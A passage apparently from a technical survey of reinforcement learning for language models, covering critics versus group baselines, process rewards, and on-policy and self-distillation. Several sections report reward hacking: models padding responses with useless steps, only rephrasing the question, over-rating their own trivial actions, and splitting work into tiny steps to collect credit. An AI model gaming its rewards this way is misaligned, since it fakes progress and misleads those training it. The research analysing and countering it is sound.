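Oddly, Sudoku was also where the critic ended up with the most weight, so its later estimates must have been useful. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a critic's inaccurate estimates early in training cause lasting damage, even if the critic later improves. *Li²SAO* (2026) likewise treats the critic's early errors as the central difficulty of training with one response per prompt, and uses group comparisons to overcome it.

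### Tokens, segments and turns

Critics usually estimate a value at every token, but few tokens are meaningful decisions. For an agent, a natural unit is the turn, in which the model writes a command and the environment responds. Turn-PPO computes advantages turn by turn. Segmental advantage estimation uses the critic's estimates only at the boundaries between segments of a response. *CAPO* (2026) assigns credit to whole actions and reports consistent improvements on a range of agent tasks.

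Longer units help the final reward reach the start of an episode. In an episode with 50 turns, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 per turn passes about 8% of the final TD error to the first turn. With the same $\lambda$ per token, almost none of it would reach the first turn. VAPO's adjustable $\lambda$ may therefore provide some of the same benefit as using turns.

Agents sometimes return to the same state, such as the same web page, which allows some of the pooling that plain text lacks. GiGPO, a method without a critic, compares what happened after each visit to a repeated state. This comparison can mislead if the outcome also depends on how the agent got there.

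Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that estimating values per step worked less well than estimating them per token. They used per-token estimates but skipped text from the environment, linking the last token of one command directly to the first token of the next. Otherwise, the critic would have to estimate values across text that the model did not choose. The best unit for estimating values probably depends on the rest of the training method, and no comparison has settled it.

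### Critics against groups

Hou and colleagues' results contradict the general rule some researchers draw from this record, that value functions perform poorly for language models and GRPO-style updates beat them. Their method, SAO, trains on each response as soon as the model finishes it, whereas GRPO waits for the slowest response in a group. They pre-train the critic on a large amount of data, update it twice for every policy update, and freeze its attention layers, which they had found to be the source of most of its instability.

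A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SAO scored 97.3% on the AIME 2025 maths competition, compared with 93.5% when trained with a version of GRPO that had the same safeguards against outdated responses. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the scores were 29.8% and 27.0%. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO to train it as an agent. A critic was not enough on its own, since standard VAPO, which also uses one, collapsed in the same kind of training.

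Both methods used 128 responses per update, but SAO spread them over 128 prompts and GRPO over 16. Some of SAO's lead may come from the wider range of prompts. A simpler baseline, the average of the last eight rewards on each prompt, also works with one response per prompt. It did reasonably well but was far behind SAO, which suggests that the critic itself contributed.

Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They describe each method by two numbers. The *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient, so it is 1 if they point the same way. The *noise scale* $\nu$ is the noise-to-signal ratio used for the lock. For an update that averages $B$ responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is about

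$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot correct a biased average. Suppose a group baseline has $c=1$ and $\nu=2{,}000$, while a critic cuts $\nu$ to 500 but its errors lower $c$ to 0.8. With 128 responses, the critic's update is closer to the true gradient, at 0.36 compared with 0.25. With 10,000 responses, the group baseline's update is closer, at 0.91 compared with 0.78. The two updates are equally close at about 2,200 responses.

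The language-model results follow this pattern. The maths runs used a 3-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran commands on a computer for up to 64 turns.

| Task | Smaller batches | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Best critic ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points (4 or 16 responses) | GRPO ahead or level (1,024 or 4,096 responses) |
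| Terminal | Critics ahead by up to 5.9 points (128 or 512 responses) | Level to within 0.6 points (2,048 responses) |

In maths, GRPO clearly overtook training with a critic only when that training relied heavily on the critic's estimates ($\alpha=0.1$). With lighter reliance, the two methods finished level. In simulated control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline worked almost exactly as well as relying on it lightly, so most of its benefit there came from reducing noise.

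Longer episodes favoured the critic. When Wei and colleagues lengthened the episodes of a simulated running robot from 5 steps to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032. This 28-fold rise over a 40-fold increase in length roughly matches the linear growth that theory predicts for a single bounded reward. GRPO can compensate with larger batches, but on the longest version of this task it never overtook any of the critics.

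Whether a critic is worth using also depends on the number of episodes per update. On the terminal tasks, training with a critic on 128 episodes per update matched GRPO on 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 episodes per update, GRPO matched the critics and used 18 to 29% less computation. A developer who can already run thousands of episodes per update therefore has little reason to add a critic.

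Pre-training the critic for the terminal tasks took 16,000 episodes. Including them raises the smaller run's total from 25,600 to 41,600, still about 41% of the 102,400 that GRPO used to reach the same score. The comparison also favours the critic because it had access to the hidden tests, which GRPO could not use. Each terminal result comes from a single training run.

Generating episodes took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on these tasks, not counting the separate computers on which the agent ran its commands. The more compute each episode takes, the fewer episodes a critic has to save to make up for the compute it uses.

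## Do step-by-step rewards help language models learn?

Step-by-step rewards can help language models learn, but many comparisons have found accuracy gains of only one or two points. The gains are larger when the scorer provides information that the final reward would take a long time to reveal. Scorers also make mistakes, and a model trained on their scores learns to write whatever they overrate.

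A *process reward* is a score for one step of a response, usually a line or a paragraph, and a *process reward model* is a model that gives these scores. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem but usually can't check a line of ordinary prose, so the step scores must be based on something else.

### Labels from people

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had people label about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. Training used the labels only up to the first mistake. The step labels therefore gave more information than a single right-or-wrong mark only when a solution was wrong, because they also showed where the first mistake was.

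The location of the first mistake can provide far more information than the fact that the attempt failed. If a wrong solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, learning its location provides $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. At a pass rate of 1%, learning that an attempt failed provides only 0.014 bits.

Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on the step labels and used it to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. On 234 questions from recent exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on outcomes. The two models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

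The researchers mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current scorer rated highly, because the scorer must have rated at least one step in each incorrectly. Training on a label improves the scorer more when the scorer couldn't have predicted that label. In the smaller experiment, a similar way of choosing solutions made training about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

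Human labels contain information that no terminal reward has supplied. But during reinforcement learning, a process reward model scores the new responses instead of people. However many steps it scores, it can't supply more information about the task than it got from its labels and pre-training. Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels produce a better scorer of finished solutions. They did not use their scorer for reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether step labels improve training.

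### Labels from sampled endings

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with sampling. A second model finished the solution eight times from each step, and a program checked the answers. A step counted as good if at least one of its eight answers was right.

Each of these endings has its own reward, as in VinePPO, so the labels contain new information. However, Wang and colleagues sampled the endings before reinforcement learning began and trained a process reward model to predict the labels. This model resembles a critic that starts with a lot of experience, because its scores are predictions of the terminal reward learned from attempts that the policy itself never made.

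The labelling rule can count wrong steps as good. If the second model recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of its eight endings will be right and the mistake will be labelled a good step.

Wang and colleagues then trained two models with PPO, using either a score at the end of the response or a score after every step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two maths tests, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level).

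| Model and test | Before PPO | Score at the end | Score at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |

Step scores added between 0.8 and 2.4 points. Both kinds of score came from a trained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether step scores would work better than a program that checks the answer.

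### Rewarding progress

A response can have a good chance of success after a bad step, if its chance was even better before. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore argue that a process reward should measure the change in the chance of success:

$$A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)=Q^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)-V^{\mu}(s_t)$$

Here $V^\mu$ is the chance of success before the step and $Q^\mu$ is the chance after it, if a policy $\mu$, called the *prover*, finishes the response. The prover can be a different model from the one in training.

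If the policy serves as its own prover, the process reward makes the average update longer without changing its direction. A policy gradient already weights each action, on average, by its advantage under the policy, and the process reward adds that same advantage again.

A different prover can change the direction of the average update, as long as each step gets credit only for its own progress. If each step also got credit for all later progress, its total credit would be the final result minus a baseline, because the intermediate values cancel as they do in a sum of TD errors. Suppose an agent still picks the lock's digits at random, and the prover picks each digit correctly 90% of the time. After a right first digit, the prover opens the lock 39% of the time and the agent once in 512 attempts. After a wrong one, neither can succeed. Rewarding progress under this prover therefore pushes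 the agent towards the right first digit about 200 times as strongly as the terminal reward does. The information comes from the prover, which must already be able to pick most of the digits correctly.

On maths problems, a prover can also be too strong, because it may solve the problem whatever the last step was, and then no step changes its chance of success. One way to build a prover of adjustable strength is to let the policy try $K$ endings and count a success if any of them is right. Suppose a good step raises the policy's own chance of success from 5% to 20%. With $K=4$, the prover's chance rises from 19% to 59%, a larger increase that makes the step easier to identify as good. With $K=100$, it rises only from 99.4% to almost 100%, so the step earns almost no reward.

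Setlur and colleagues trained scorers to predict progress and used them to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. These models matched the accuracy of models trained on outcome scores in about a sixth of the training iterations, and their final accuracy was about 7 points higher. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both, even though the models in training soon overtook it. The extra information came from endings sampled by the prover, and the comparison of iterations doesn't include the computation used to sample them.

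### Step scores from outcomes alone

Some methods produce step scores without any step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls these scores *implicit* and says that they rely on weaker evidence, such as outcomes or the model's own judgement. One kind uses two language models, a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a second model $\pi_\phi$. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) represents the outcome reward of a response $y$ as

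$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until $r(y)$ is high for correct responses and low for wrong ones. The sum has one term per token, and each term can serve as that token's reward.

The terms behave much like TD errors. Their sum up to any point in the response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's possible continuations, because the probability ratio for the rest of the response averages 1 under the reference model. The running total is therefore a kind of critic's estimate, and each token's reward is the change in that estimate.

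PRIME, a 2025 method, uses such rewards in reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover it, PRIME keeps training $\pi_\phi$ on the outcomes of the policy's latest responses and combines the token rewards with the outcome reward. Like a critic trained on the same outcomes, the token rewards add no information about the reward function, so any benefit must come from better credit assignment.

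*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* also found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training of an implicit model brought no further improvement. Those labels also came from outcomes, though from additional attempts, so the implicit model may already have learned most of the information they contain.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without process rewards

The DeepSeek-R1 paper (2025) lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It says that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale. The paper also says that a learned scorer inevitably leads to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to earn reward without doing the task better. Retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the training. DeepSeek's researchers still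 considered process reward models good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

DeepSeek probably lost little by not using step-by-step rewards at the time. Setlur and colleagues report that earlier automatic process rewards gave a gain of 1 to 2% over outcome scores in reinforcement learning.

Some researchers have since tried to judge steps more objectively. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that developers removed opportunities for gaming when they checked final answers with a program, and that process reward models bring those opportunities back at the level of steps. It proposes using a program to check each step too, against a declared description of the step's inputs and outputs. The model must then build its solution from operations that have such descriptions. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step labels on Lean, a program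 that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a scorer for proofs written in ordinary language. A formal check adds new information about a step, but the trained scorer can still make mistakes.

### How models exploit step scores

Adding up step scores rewards a model for writing more steps. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to each correct step and 0.2 to each wrong one. A response that solves a problem in three correct steps scores 2.7, and one with two correct steps and then a mistake scores 2.0. If the model restates the question twice before the mistake, the second response gains two correct but useless steps and its score rises to 3.8.

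| How the scores become a reward | Correct, 3 steps | Wrong, 3 steps | Wrong, padded to 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum, after subtracting 0.9 and capping each score at 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Sum of the changes, starting from 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

With the sum, the padded wrong answer earns more than the correct one. Averaging fixes the order but still pays the model for padding.

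Longer responses also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. If it randomly overrates one step in fifty, a 100-step response contains at least one overrated step 87% of the time. Training then makes steps similar to the overrated ones more common, so the errors are no longer random.

Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy after each step with a strong prover's chance of solving the problem from that point, instead of the change in that chance. The prover could solve the problem just as well after a restatement of the question as before it, so restating it still earned a reward. The policy learned to only rephrase the question and never solved it.

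Agents can exploit their own judgement in the same way. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on text games, including one where the agent has to find its way around a house and cook a meal. After each episode, the agent reviewed everything that had happened and marked each of its actions +1 or −1. An agent based on LLaMA3-8B marked 81% of its "inventory" actions +1, although these only list what it is carrying. They rose from 8.5% of its actions before training to 24.3% after training with the marks as rewards.

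Before training, the model's marks agreed with human labels on 67% of a sample of 764 actions. If useful and useless actions were equally common and the errors were random, each mark would carry about 0.09 bits about whether the action was useful. Over an episode of 19 actions, that could add up to 1.7 bits, more than a pass-or-fail reward can carry. Yet the marks raised the agent's success on unseen cooking games only from 24.5% to 25.6%. The errors favoured particular actions rather than occurring at random, and the agent could easily repeat those actions.

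### The minimum, clipping and progress

If the reward is the lowest score in the response, padding can't raise it, and a high score on one step can't make up for a mistake elsewhere. PURE, introduced in *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), values each step by the lowest score from that point on. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that summing the scores accumulates the scorer's errors and lets the model exploit steps that were scored too high. *Stop Summation* reports that training with sums collapsed almost immediately, while using the minimum matched the performance of training on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps.

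The minimum step score is vulnerable to the opposite error. If a scorer wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, a correct solution with 50 steps has a 64% chance of containing at least one of these low scores. Long solutions therefore often earn low rewards even when they are right.

Clipping limits a response's total reward. In the fourth row of the table, a step that scores 0.9 or more gets zero reward and a lower-scoring step gets a negative reward, so extra steps can never raise the total. With this threshold, if correct steps typically scored 0.85, each would lower the total by 0.05, and the model would have a reason to write as few steps as possible. Gao, Xu and colleagues found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) that models got high process rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, and that process rewards could make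 training worse than rewarding success alone. When they limited the total with clipping and a reward based on the difference between neighbouring scores, training improved every model they tested.

Rewarding progress limits the total reward in the same way as potential-based shaping. A step that leaves the chance of success unchanged, such as restating the question, earns nothing. The best evidence for this remedy is the sixfold speed-up with the Gemma models, but that experiment compared progress only with outcome scores. Setlur and colleagues compared progress with other kinds of step score only for search, where a model writes several candidate steps and a scorer selects which to continue. There, adding progress to the policy's own estimated chance of success reached the same accuracy with about an eighth of the compute.

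### Rewarding only a correct beginning

Liu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about prefix rewards, also tested the idea on language models in January 2026. They used a process reward model only to find the first mistake in a failed response. They chose this task because it has a clear right answer, so the model's accuracy can be measured, whereas nobody can say whether a step deserves a score of 0.6 or 0.7.

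The VPPO method gives a reward of 1 to every token in a correct response. In a failed response, the tokens in the correct beginning get 0.5 and the rest get 0. Training then subtracts the average over the group. If every response in a group fails and the first third of each is correct, the tokens in that third get an advantage of +0.33 and the others get −0.17. VPPO therefore still gets an update from this prompt, while GRPO would get none.

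Failed responses often begin correctly. In 3,000 failed responses, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and on average 34% of the steps came before it. Liu and colleagues also found that on eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, a model failed all 32 attempts but found the right answer when it continued from the correct beginning of one of its failures. They take this as a sign that the model often has the knowledge it needs but goes off track. However, they sampled 32 continuations from each beginning, which could mean about a thousand extra attempts per problem. A model with a pass rate of 0.3%, with or without a correct beginning, would fail 32 attempts in a row 91% of the time but succeed at least once in a thousand attempts 95% of the time.

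The three trained models have 4 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives each model's average accuracy on eight maths tests. The third column is for an earlier method that averages the step scores and combines that average with the outcome reward.

| Model | GRPO | Averaged step scores | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

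VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO and took about 10% longer per training step. The gain was larger, at 2.5 to 6.6 points, in the share of AIME problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. Averaging the step scores did worse than not using them. Averaging gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the update doesn't use the scorer's information about where the mistake was.

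Even this limited use of a scorer could be exploited. The model marked its own steps by writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole correct beginning, the model began to split its work into many small steps. A large step containing a mistake earned nothing, but splitting it earned the model credit for the small steps before the mistake. This is an example of the difficulty DeepSeek had in defining a step.

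The remedy was to give no reward for the last part of each correct beginning, a stretch as long as the question. Most small steps just before a mistake then received no reward. The models wrote far fewer steps and performed better, although Liu and colleagues doubt that this length is best for every task.

### Anchoring the scores to the final result

Developers can also tie the step scores to the result of the episode. Yao and colleagues give their agent an extra reward when the scores it gives its own steps agree with its actual performance. An agent that rates most of its steps as good but completes little of the task loses reward.

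With this calibration, inventory actions fell from 24.3% of all actions to 14.3%, still above the original 8.5%. Success on unseen cooking games rose from 25.6% to 28.9%. The agent's judgements agreed with the human labels 72% of the time, up from 67% before training. The calibration only compares the overall level of the marks with the overall result, so an agent could still satisfy it while approving of the wrong actions.

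Yao and colleagues also replaced the step scores with random ones. Success fell to 19.0%, below the 24.5% of an agent without step scores. The random scores were just as dense but carried no information, so they could only add noise. With reversed scores, success fell to 0.2%.

Including the final result in the reward is not enough by itself, since the averaging method that did worse than GRPO also included it.

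### Behaviour the model almost never produces

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026), Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues tested whether a more detailed reward can teach a model to do something it almost never does. They used tasks simple enough that they could design a nearly ideal reward, which avoids most of the scorer's errors.

In the first task, a model must produce a 68-character film quotation. The sparse reward depends on whether the response contains the exact quotation. The denser reward is based on *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quotation. For a response no longer than the quotation, this reward has 69 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.1 bits.

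The second task is a single problem from AIME 2025. Another language model, with 32 billion parameters, checks each response for five milestones on the way to the solution and gives partial credit for each one reached. A correct final answer earns the full reward of 1.

| Model and task | Before training | Sparse reward | Denser reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
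| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new behaviour if the reward is dense and accurate enough. They blame sparse rewards for the common finding that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Their results support this conclusion for behaviour that is rare before training, but not for behaviour that is absent. The 8-billion-parameter model never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and the denser reward didn't help.

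A low starting rate doesn't always prevent a model from learning with a sparse reward either. Another model, Qwen2-7B, initially produced the quotation 3.5% of the time, close to the starting rate on the AIME problem. With the sparse reward, its rate showed no visible improvement for about 40 training steps and then rose to 99.9%.

Both denser rewards score the whole response once, so they are terminal rewards with more possible values. They distinguish better failures from worse ones but don't directly help with credit assignment. The extra information comes from the researchers, who gave the quotation to the reward function and wrote the milestones from a known solution. Training and testing also used the same AIME problem, so the 92.2% doesn't show that the model got better at other problems.

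The researchers expected the model to exploit even this carefully designed reward. They made later milestones worth more than earlier ones to discourage it from stopping halfway. They also subtracted 0.3 for looping without reaching the answer, and 0.5 for not giving a final answer in the required format. They did not test these safeguards separately.

Partial credit can also hinder learning. A response with one wrong character in the quotation still gets about 98.5% of the edit-distance reward. When Clay and colleagues first trained a model on the quotation and then used reinforcement learning, the model produced the exact text less often with the denser reward than with the sparse one.

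On the AIME problem, Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer. With the denser reward, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer in 128 attempts. They see this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. However, a response without the right answer can earn at most 0.6, and it can earn that either by reaching all five milestones or by giving 118 instead of 117.

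## What can an agent learn from an episode besides its reward?

An agent can learn far more than one bit from an episode if it has another source of information, such as a teacher, an error message or its own observations. The one-bit limit applies only to what a policy gradient learns from a single pass-or-fail reward. Not all of the extra information is about the task.

### A teacher's judgement of every token

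In *on-policy distillation*, a model (the student) writes its own response, and another model (the teacher) scores every token of it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, gives token $y_t$ the reward

$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_S(y_t)}$$

Here $\pi_T(y_t)$ and $\pi_S(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the token $y_t$ after the same prompt and the same text so far. The reward is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did. The average reward over the tokens the student might pick is minus the *reverse KL divergence* between the two models, which is zero when they give every token the same probability. Each token's advantage is its own reward and doesn't include the rewards of later tokens.

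The teacher processes the student's response in a single pass, which takes much less time than writing its own, and the response doesn't have to be finished. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

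Suppose the teacher on the lock picks each digit correctly 90% of the time and the student still picks at random. Each right digit then earns +0.59 and each wrong one −1.61. A single failed attempt shows which digit the teacher prefers in all ten places, which gives the student 10 bits of information, compared with 0.011 from the terminal reward. The noise-to-signal ratio falls from 1,023 to 0.22, because the rewards for right and wrong digits both push the student toward the right digit. This requires a teacher that already knows the code.

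Thinking Machines say that distillation teaches $O(N)$ bits per episode, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of tokens, $N$. The general limit for dense rewards allows this, but each score counts toward the limit only to the extent that the student could not have predicted it. A token's score therefore provides very little information where the teacher and student nearly always agree.

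The updates are also very uneven. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, analysed a common version of the loss. For each token, the size of the gradient with respect to the student's output scores is

$$2\,\big(1-\pi_S(y_t)\big)\,\big|\log\pi_T(y_t)-\log\pi_S(y_t)\big|$$

For the same disagreement with the teacher, a token the student gave a 10% probability gets an update 90 times as large as one it gave 99%. In the maths experiments, tokens the student gave a low probability accounted for a disproportionate share of the total update, partly because the two models also disagreed more about them.

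### The 50- to 100-fold saving

Thinking Machines measured the benefit by training the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, first with reinforcement learning and then by distillation. The reinforcement learning run took 70 steps on maths problems. The trained model then served as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original, which reached the teacher's score on the AIME 2024 competition in fewer than ten steps. Distillation also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches, so it used 50 to 100 times less compute in total.

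This experiment measures how quickly a model can copy a policy that reinforcement learning has already found. Finding that policy in the first place still takes the 70 steps of reinforcement learning. The teacher was also unusually easy to copy because it had the same architecture and starting point as the student. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies, and distillation as a shortcut to a strategy once someone has found it.

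The Qwen3 team separately found that reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800, excluding the time spent training the teacher. Thinking Machines also report that on-policy distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute than supervised training on teacher-written text, a figure that relies on extrapolating from 400,000 training prompts to 2 million.

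Supervised training and on-policy distillation both provide a signal at every token, but they differ in which model writes the text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied this while keeping the rest of the training the same. On three reasoning tasks, the best average accuracy was 72% when the student wrote the text and 73% when the teacher did. Students trained on their own text did better on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. With a good teacher, most of the benefit may therefore come from its token-by-token signal, whichever model writes the text.

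A teacher also doesn't remove the need to explore. Suppose the one-digit agent picks the right digit with probability 0.001, and its teacher picks it with probability 0.9. The average update from reverse KL is about nine times as large as the one from a pass-or-fail reward, but both are tiny because the agent rarely tries the right digit. *Forward KL*, which weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's, gives an update about 100 times as large as reverse KL. Thinking Machines therefore usually begins with supervised training, which makes the teacher's tokens more likely, and then uses on-policy distillation.

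### How many of the teacher's bits concern the task?

An agent can also learn a teacher's habits from the teacher's scores. Suppose the teacher always ends with three zeros on the version of the lock that ignores its last three digits. The scores still provide 10 bits, but only 7 are about the lock, and the other 3 are about the teacher. The scores favour the zeros in every episode, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would not favour any particular ending over many episodes.

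For language models, the two kinds of information are hard to separate. Thinking Machines trained a student on 5,120 responses to a single maths problem, and the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. The answer to one problem about limits can't have taught the student to solve competition problems in general, so most of the useful information must have been about how the teacher works through a problem, which you could call either style or skill.

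Sometimes the goal is for the student to learn the teacher's habits. In another of their experiments, training on company documents had lowered an assistant's score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from an earlier version of the model raised the score to 83%, and its knowledge of the documents also improved slightly.

How much the student learns also depends on how well it matches the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a student learned more from a teacher whose reasoning was closer to its own than from one with higher benchmark scores. A teacher can also score higher without having learned anything new to the student, in which case the student gains little from its judgements.

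Piskorz and colleagues found that on-policy distillation with reverse KL can reduce the transfer of incidental features of the teacher's style. If the student never produces a phrase the teacher uses often, it gets no reward for using it. But the student can also lose useful uncertainty, settling on one option where the teacher gives several a substantial probability. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the teacher was highly uncertain about 18.5% of tokens, while the student it had trained was highly uncertain about only 6.8%.

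### The model as its own teacher

In *self-distillation*, a model can act as its own teacher. It answers a prompt, then scores that answer with extra information added to the prompt, such as an error message or a correct solution. This works because a model can often recognise a mistake after reading feedback, even if it could not avoid the mistake beforehand.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. With $x$ as the prompt, $y_{<t}$ as the response so far and $f$ as the feedback, every possible token $v$ at each position gets the advantage

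$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

In the paper's example, a model is asked to write a program that lists the numbers up to but not including $n$, and its program mistakenly includes $n$. When the feedback "Don't include n" is added to the prompt, the model assigns a lower probability to the few tokens that set the end of the range, while its other probabilities hardly change. The advantages therefore identify the tokens responsible for the mistake, even though the feedback doesn't specify them. This takes little extra computation because the model only processes its existing answer again.

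Error messages can contain far more than one bit. As with dense rewards, the information in the update is at most the entropy of the feedback given what the agent did. In the lock example, even the position of the first wrong digit provided 2 bits. A real error message may give the line where a program failed and the input that caused the failure.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. They also varied the feedback:

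| Feedback in the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the same model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Test output and a solution together helped more than either alone. Adding the original attempt made the self-teacher more likely to repeat it, and the student then explored less.

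SDPO uses richer feedback than GRPO and gives each token its own advantage. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the advantages over each response, which left a single advantage for each response, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the richer feedback helped even without better credit assignment. Giving each token its own advantage improved the results further.

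Experiments on science questions and tool use show that SDPO can also help without any new information. The only feedback was a successful response from the same batch, which the rewards had already identified. SDPO still averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The rewards contained the same information for both methods, so SDPO must have made better use of it.

Textual feedback is especially useful before the first success, when a group baseline gives no update. Hübotter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately on each of nine problems that it almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training and 35.6% for putting past feedback in the prompt instead of training on it. On most of the hard problems they tried, the self-teacher initially failed every time even with feedback,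 so its scores were useful before it could write a solution.

SDPO relies on the model's ability to interpret feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Does a reflection add information?

Some methods have the model write its own feedback. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to analyse a completed attempt and its outcome in two to five bullet points. These points are added before the original prompt, and the model given this longer prompt acts as the teacher for new attempts made from the original prompt alone.

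The paper says that this turns the $O(1)$ bits of a terminal reward into $O(T)$ bits, where $T$ is the number of tokens. The self-teacher gives a score at every token, but the reflection can't contain more information about the reward function than the attempt and its outcome did. If the outcome is only pass or fail and the agent observed nothing else, the data processing inequality still limits the reflection to one bit about the reward function. A reflection can add computation, such as by finding an arithmetic error that was already visible in the attempt.

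Liu, Shi and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 using about a quarter of the compute that GRPO needed. They also report better results than distillation from a separate 72-billion-parameter teacher.

### When the self-teacher knows too much

Self-distillation on varied maths problems can make a model much worse. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran SDPO on about 14,000 such problems, with a full solution as the feedback. One model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

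The paper traces the damage to the loss of words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". On 100 problems, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per response and used 182 such words when it had no solution to look at. When it could see a full solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used nine. A self-teacher with the solution therefore gives these words a low probability, and the student learns to stop using them, even though it doesn't have the solution and still needs to check its work.

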